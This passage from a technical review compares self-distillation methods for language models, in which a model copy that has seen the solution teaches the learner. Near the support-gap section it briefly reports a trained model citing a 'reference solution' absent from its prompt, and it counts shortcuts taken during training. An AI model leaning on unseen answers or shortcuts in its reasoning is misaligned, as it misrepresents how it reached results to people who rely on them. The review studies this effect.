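In travel planning, the best version nearly matched DeepSeek's 45.0%. It also beat copying DeepSeek's runs together with their reasoning, even though π-Distill never uses that reasoning. In retail, the learner remained far below DeepSeek's 51.3%. The airline results are too noisy to rank the methods, with only 50 test tasks and standard deviations of up to six points. The preprint's text attributes a six-point airline gain to π-Distill, but its table lists that gain under self-distillation with reward.

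More informative records were not always better for π-Distill. The more a record changed the model's behaviour at the start, the worse the learner tended to perform without it. Some records initially lowered the informed role's score, and the model had to learn how to use them. By contrast, when the record contained only tool names and $\alpha$ was 1, the two roles soon became almost identical and the informed role learned to ignore the record. Training both roles equally was most reliable.

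### Failed attempts

The expert's advantage is largest when the learner has gone wrong, which is also when the learner is least able to match the expert. In a September preprint, Hossain and colleagues cut off a model's attempts at different points and had it continue from there, with or without the solution. The table shows how often Qwen3-1.7B and the larger Qwen3-4B then reached the right answer.

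| Information for the continuation | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 1.7B | Correct attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Final answer | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |

The irreducible loss described earlier remains wherever the informed copy's next word depends on the solution. But a mathematical solution, unlike the position of weak ice, follows from the problem, so a strong enough learner could work it out. The informed copy would then have no advantage. The smaller gap at 4B fits this explanation.

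Much of that remaining advantage seems to come from having the answer. Hossain and colleagues removed the final answer from the solution and considered only problems where the answer did not appear elsewhere in the text. The reasoning alone raised recovery by 13 points at 1.7B but by only one point at 4B.

In ordinary training of the 1.7B model, only 28% of attempts reached a correct answer, so most of the supervision fell on the other 72%. Most of those hit the length limit before giving an answer. The recovery test used attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so its figures may not apply to unfinished attempts.

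Hossain and colleagues propose a remedy called OASIS, which samples eight attempts at each problem and applies the same loss only to the shortest correct one. The informed copy receives another of the model's own attempts, usually an unsuccessful one, instead of the solution. On three sets of competition problems, OASIS gained 3.2 to 3.8 points over the untrained model at each of three sizes. Ordinary self-distillation gained 3.1 points at 1.7B parameters, 2.0 at 4B and 0.1 at 8B.

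The ordinary method's near-zero gain at 8B is not a firm limit. With more training, it gained about 2.2 points at 8B and practically tied with OASIS at 4B. In that comparison, OASIS had to generate four times as many attempts, though it did not need written solutions.

### The support gap

A June preprint by Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, measures how much of the informed copy's probability falls on words that the learner finds implausible. This is the support gap,

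$$M_t=\sum_{v\notin S_t}\pi_E(v\mid x,r,y_{<t}),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of words the learner considers plausible at that point. In 1,000 mathematics examples, the gap increased towards the end of an attempt and with longer reference solutions. When the sequence exceeded 1,024 tokens, the increase was substantial over the last 40% of the attempt. One trained model even appealed to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt.

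The informed copy is still unreliable when it has the full solution. It solved about 90% of problems within four tries when the solution was under 128 tokens, but only 9.09% when the solution was 768 to 1,024 tokens. Since 9.09% is one in eleven, the group with the longest solutions may have contained very few problems.

Zhang therefore uses two informed copies. One receives the full solution, and the other receives the first half without the final answer. Their probabilities combine as

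$$\pi_\lambda(v)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{half}}(v)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{full}}(v)^{\lambda}.$$

Suppose that after "50 + 33 =", the copy with the full solution gives "67" a probability of 90%, the other copy gives it 1%, and both put the rest on "83". With $\lambda=0.6$, the learner's target for "67" drops from 90% to about 37%. The full solution still influences the target, but much less for words that only the final answer supports.

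With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method averaged 70.3% over seven tests in mathematics, code, science and medicine, compared with 67.9% for ordinary self-distillation and 65.2% for the half-solution alone. The mathematics results are weaker than they look, because the two reported scores, 74.6% and 57.5%, match the best results at different values of $\lambda$, 0.8 and 0.6 respectively. At 0.8, the method scored 55.0% on the second test, the same as ordinary self-distillation. At 0.6, it scored 71.6% on the first test, compared with 71.0% for ordinary self-distillation.

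At the end of training, Zhang counted 18 shortcuts with the new method and 23 with the ordinary one. The averages over all 21 checkpoints, 7.5 and 13.0, are better evidence of a reduction.

### Does the solution matter?

Adding a solution to the prompt changes the style and length of the text the expert favours, as well as what it can work out. Qwen3 models, which most of these studies use, also have two modes. In thinking mode the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering, and in direct mode it answers without one. In the original recipe, the learner writes in direct mode and the informed copy scores in thinking mode, so their predictions differ even if neither has the solution. Hossain and colleagues attribute 55% of the divergence for the 1.7B model to the thinking-mode format, 15% to the wording around the solution, and 30% to the solution itself.

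Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) removed the solution but kept the teacher and student in different modes in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, a September preprint. They tested Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B on four sets of competition problems. The average score in thinking mode was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after training with the solution, and 55.4% after training without it. Most of the gain therefore came from the difference in modes.

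*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, another September preprint (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), compares different wordings of the same reasoning. Each of its 5,319 problems has six references with the same final answer, ranging from the bare answer (13 tokens on average) to a complete reasoning trace (4,916 tokens). Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points on similar test problems when trained without a reference, and between 2.2 and 3.1 points when trained with one. The gains did not increase steadily with the length of the reference. A polished solution produced the largest gain, but its advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons.

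The complete trace mattered more in SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family. Halfway through training, the version trained with complete traces scored two points higher than the one trained without a reference. By the end, every version scored below the untrained model, although the one trained with complete traces had lost the least.

A shorter, more abstract hint can also replace the full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, a September preprint, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the informed copy the full solution, a named strategy, a general description of the problem, its category, or the bare answer. The full solution did best at 1.7B, but a description averaging 25 tokens beat it by 1.4 points at 4B, and a strategy averaging 39 tokens beat it by 1.6 at 8B. Across three training runs, descriptions and categories scored higher on average than full solutions at both larger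 sizes. The main comparison has no run without any context, so it can't separate the value of these hints from the effect of the difference in modes.

In an August preprint, Ichihara and colleagues went further and gave the informed copy the solution to a different problem, with a note that it was not a hint. This worked as well as the right solution for the 1.7B model and better for the 4B and 8B models. The learner and expert both used direct mode for the two larger models.

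The next table shows average gains over the untrained model, in percentage points. Gains can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies used different tests, modes and ways of choosing a checkpoint. For Zhang, Chow and colleagues, both solution columns show results from their polished solutions. A dash marks a comparison not covered here.

| Study and model | Modes in training (learner / expert) | Right solution | Bare answer | Another problem's solution | Nothing extra |
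|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ichihara and colleagues, 4B | Direct / direct | +4.4 | −3.4 | +7.4 | −17.8 |
| Ichihara and colleagues, 8B | Direct / direct | +10.7 | – | +21.0 | – |
| Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 1.7B | Direct / thinking | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Tian and colleagues, 1.7B | Direct / thinking | +8.0 | +6.2 | – | – |
| Tian and colleagues, 8B | Direct / thinking | +4.5 | +4.6 | – | – |
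| Li, Xue and colleagues, average of three sizes | Direct / thinking | +2.7 | – | – | +1.9 |

Tian and colleagues probably overstate their gains, because they report the best of eight checkpoints on each test but score the untrained model only once. This bias matters less when comparing one hint with another.

Studies disagree most sharply about what happens when the expert is shown the solution to a different problem. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found that swapping in an unrelated reference lowered accuracy by about two points in each of two single-run comparisons. Ichihara and colleagues found that an unrelated solution nearly doubled the gain for an 8B model. Their 4B model did even better with one fixed algebra example throughout training than with varied examples, and putting an error into that example's solution did no harm. The expert's prompt still matters, since using either a trivial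 example, 1+1, or a set of physics problems left the model worse than before training. However, Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition only once.

Those large gains may reflect a change in how the model answers more than a new ability. Ichihara and colleagues tested the two larger models in direct mode, in which Qwen3 performs well below its ability. Li, Xue and colleagues' untrained models averaged 15.8% in direct mode and 53.5% in thinking mode. A substantial worked solution, even to a different problem, could prompt fuller reasoning in direct mode. But Li, Xue and colleagues found no gain when the expert and learner both used direct mode and the expert had the right solution, so the effect also depends on other training settings.

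The missing solution does not easily explain why the 4B model collapsed from 18.7% to 0.8% when its teacher was given nothing extra. Zhang, Chow and colleagues point out that two copies with the same prompt, mode and scoring temperature agree exactly at the start, so the loss is zero and there is nothing to learn. The collapse suggests some other difference between the copies, or unstable training.

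The results from mismatched modes are fairly consistent. Most of the gain remains when the teacher hasn't seen a solution, and seeing a relevant one adds perhaps a point or two. The results from matched modes don't yet agree with each other.

### From competition problems to other tasks

Most of the gains above are on competition mathematics, which closely resembles the training problems. Tian and colleagues also tested multilingual mathematics, science questions and two kinds of logic puzzle. No single context was best across these tests at any model size. The best context beat the full solution by at most 2.1 points, and each result comes from one training run.

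Penaloza and colleagues also tested models trained on retail service on a task further from their training, answering questions with a search tool. At 8B, self-distillation with reward and two of the three π-Distill versions did better than training the model to copy runs that included their reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. At 4B, copying followed by reinforcement learning did best, and self-distillation with reward did much worse. Reinforcement learning alone made every model worse at searching than it was before training.

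Improvement in one mode may not carry over to the other. In SmolLM3, the complete trace had a two-point advantage in thinking mode but a 10.6-point disadvantage in direct mode.

### Does the learner stop checking its work?

A copy that has seen the answer rarely needs to write "wait" or recheck a step, just as the expert in Tiger Door never needs to press the button. A learner that imitates this copy could stop checking its steps, even though it still needs to. According to Zhang, Chow and colleagues, Kaur and colleagues proposed this in 2026 to explain why self-distillation can harm models that already reason at length.

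Two other papers have replicated the harm. When Li, Xue and colleagues used thinking mode for both teacher and learner, the average score fell from 53.5% to 50.7% and answers became 18% longer. In experiments by Zhang, Chow and colleagues, both model families improved when the learner trained on short direct attempts but got worse when it trained on long thinking-mode ones.

There is also direct evidence of pressure against checking. Zhang, Chow and colleagues measured the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check" where the learner had written them. All six references lowered it on average. Li, Xue and colleagues counted such words in the direct-mode answers of Qwen3-4B after training with the full solution:

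| Answers containing | Before training | Expert in direct mode | Expert in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 31.6% | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| Other signs of self-correction | 35.7% | 21.0% | 49.9% |

An expert in direct mode made these expressions rarer, while an expert in thinking mode made them more common, even though both had the solution. So the expert's usual style can outweigh the effect of having the answer.

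It is also unclear whether losing these words causes the harm. In Zhang, Chow and colleagues' study, training pushed the learner away from these words both where it helped and where it hurt. When the researchers removed or reduced the loss at those words, the learner used them about as often as before, and its accuracy did not improve. They changed the loss only where the learner had already written such a word, so they did not test whether encouraging more checking would help. Counting these words is also a crude measure of checking, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything and can check a step without using such a word.
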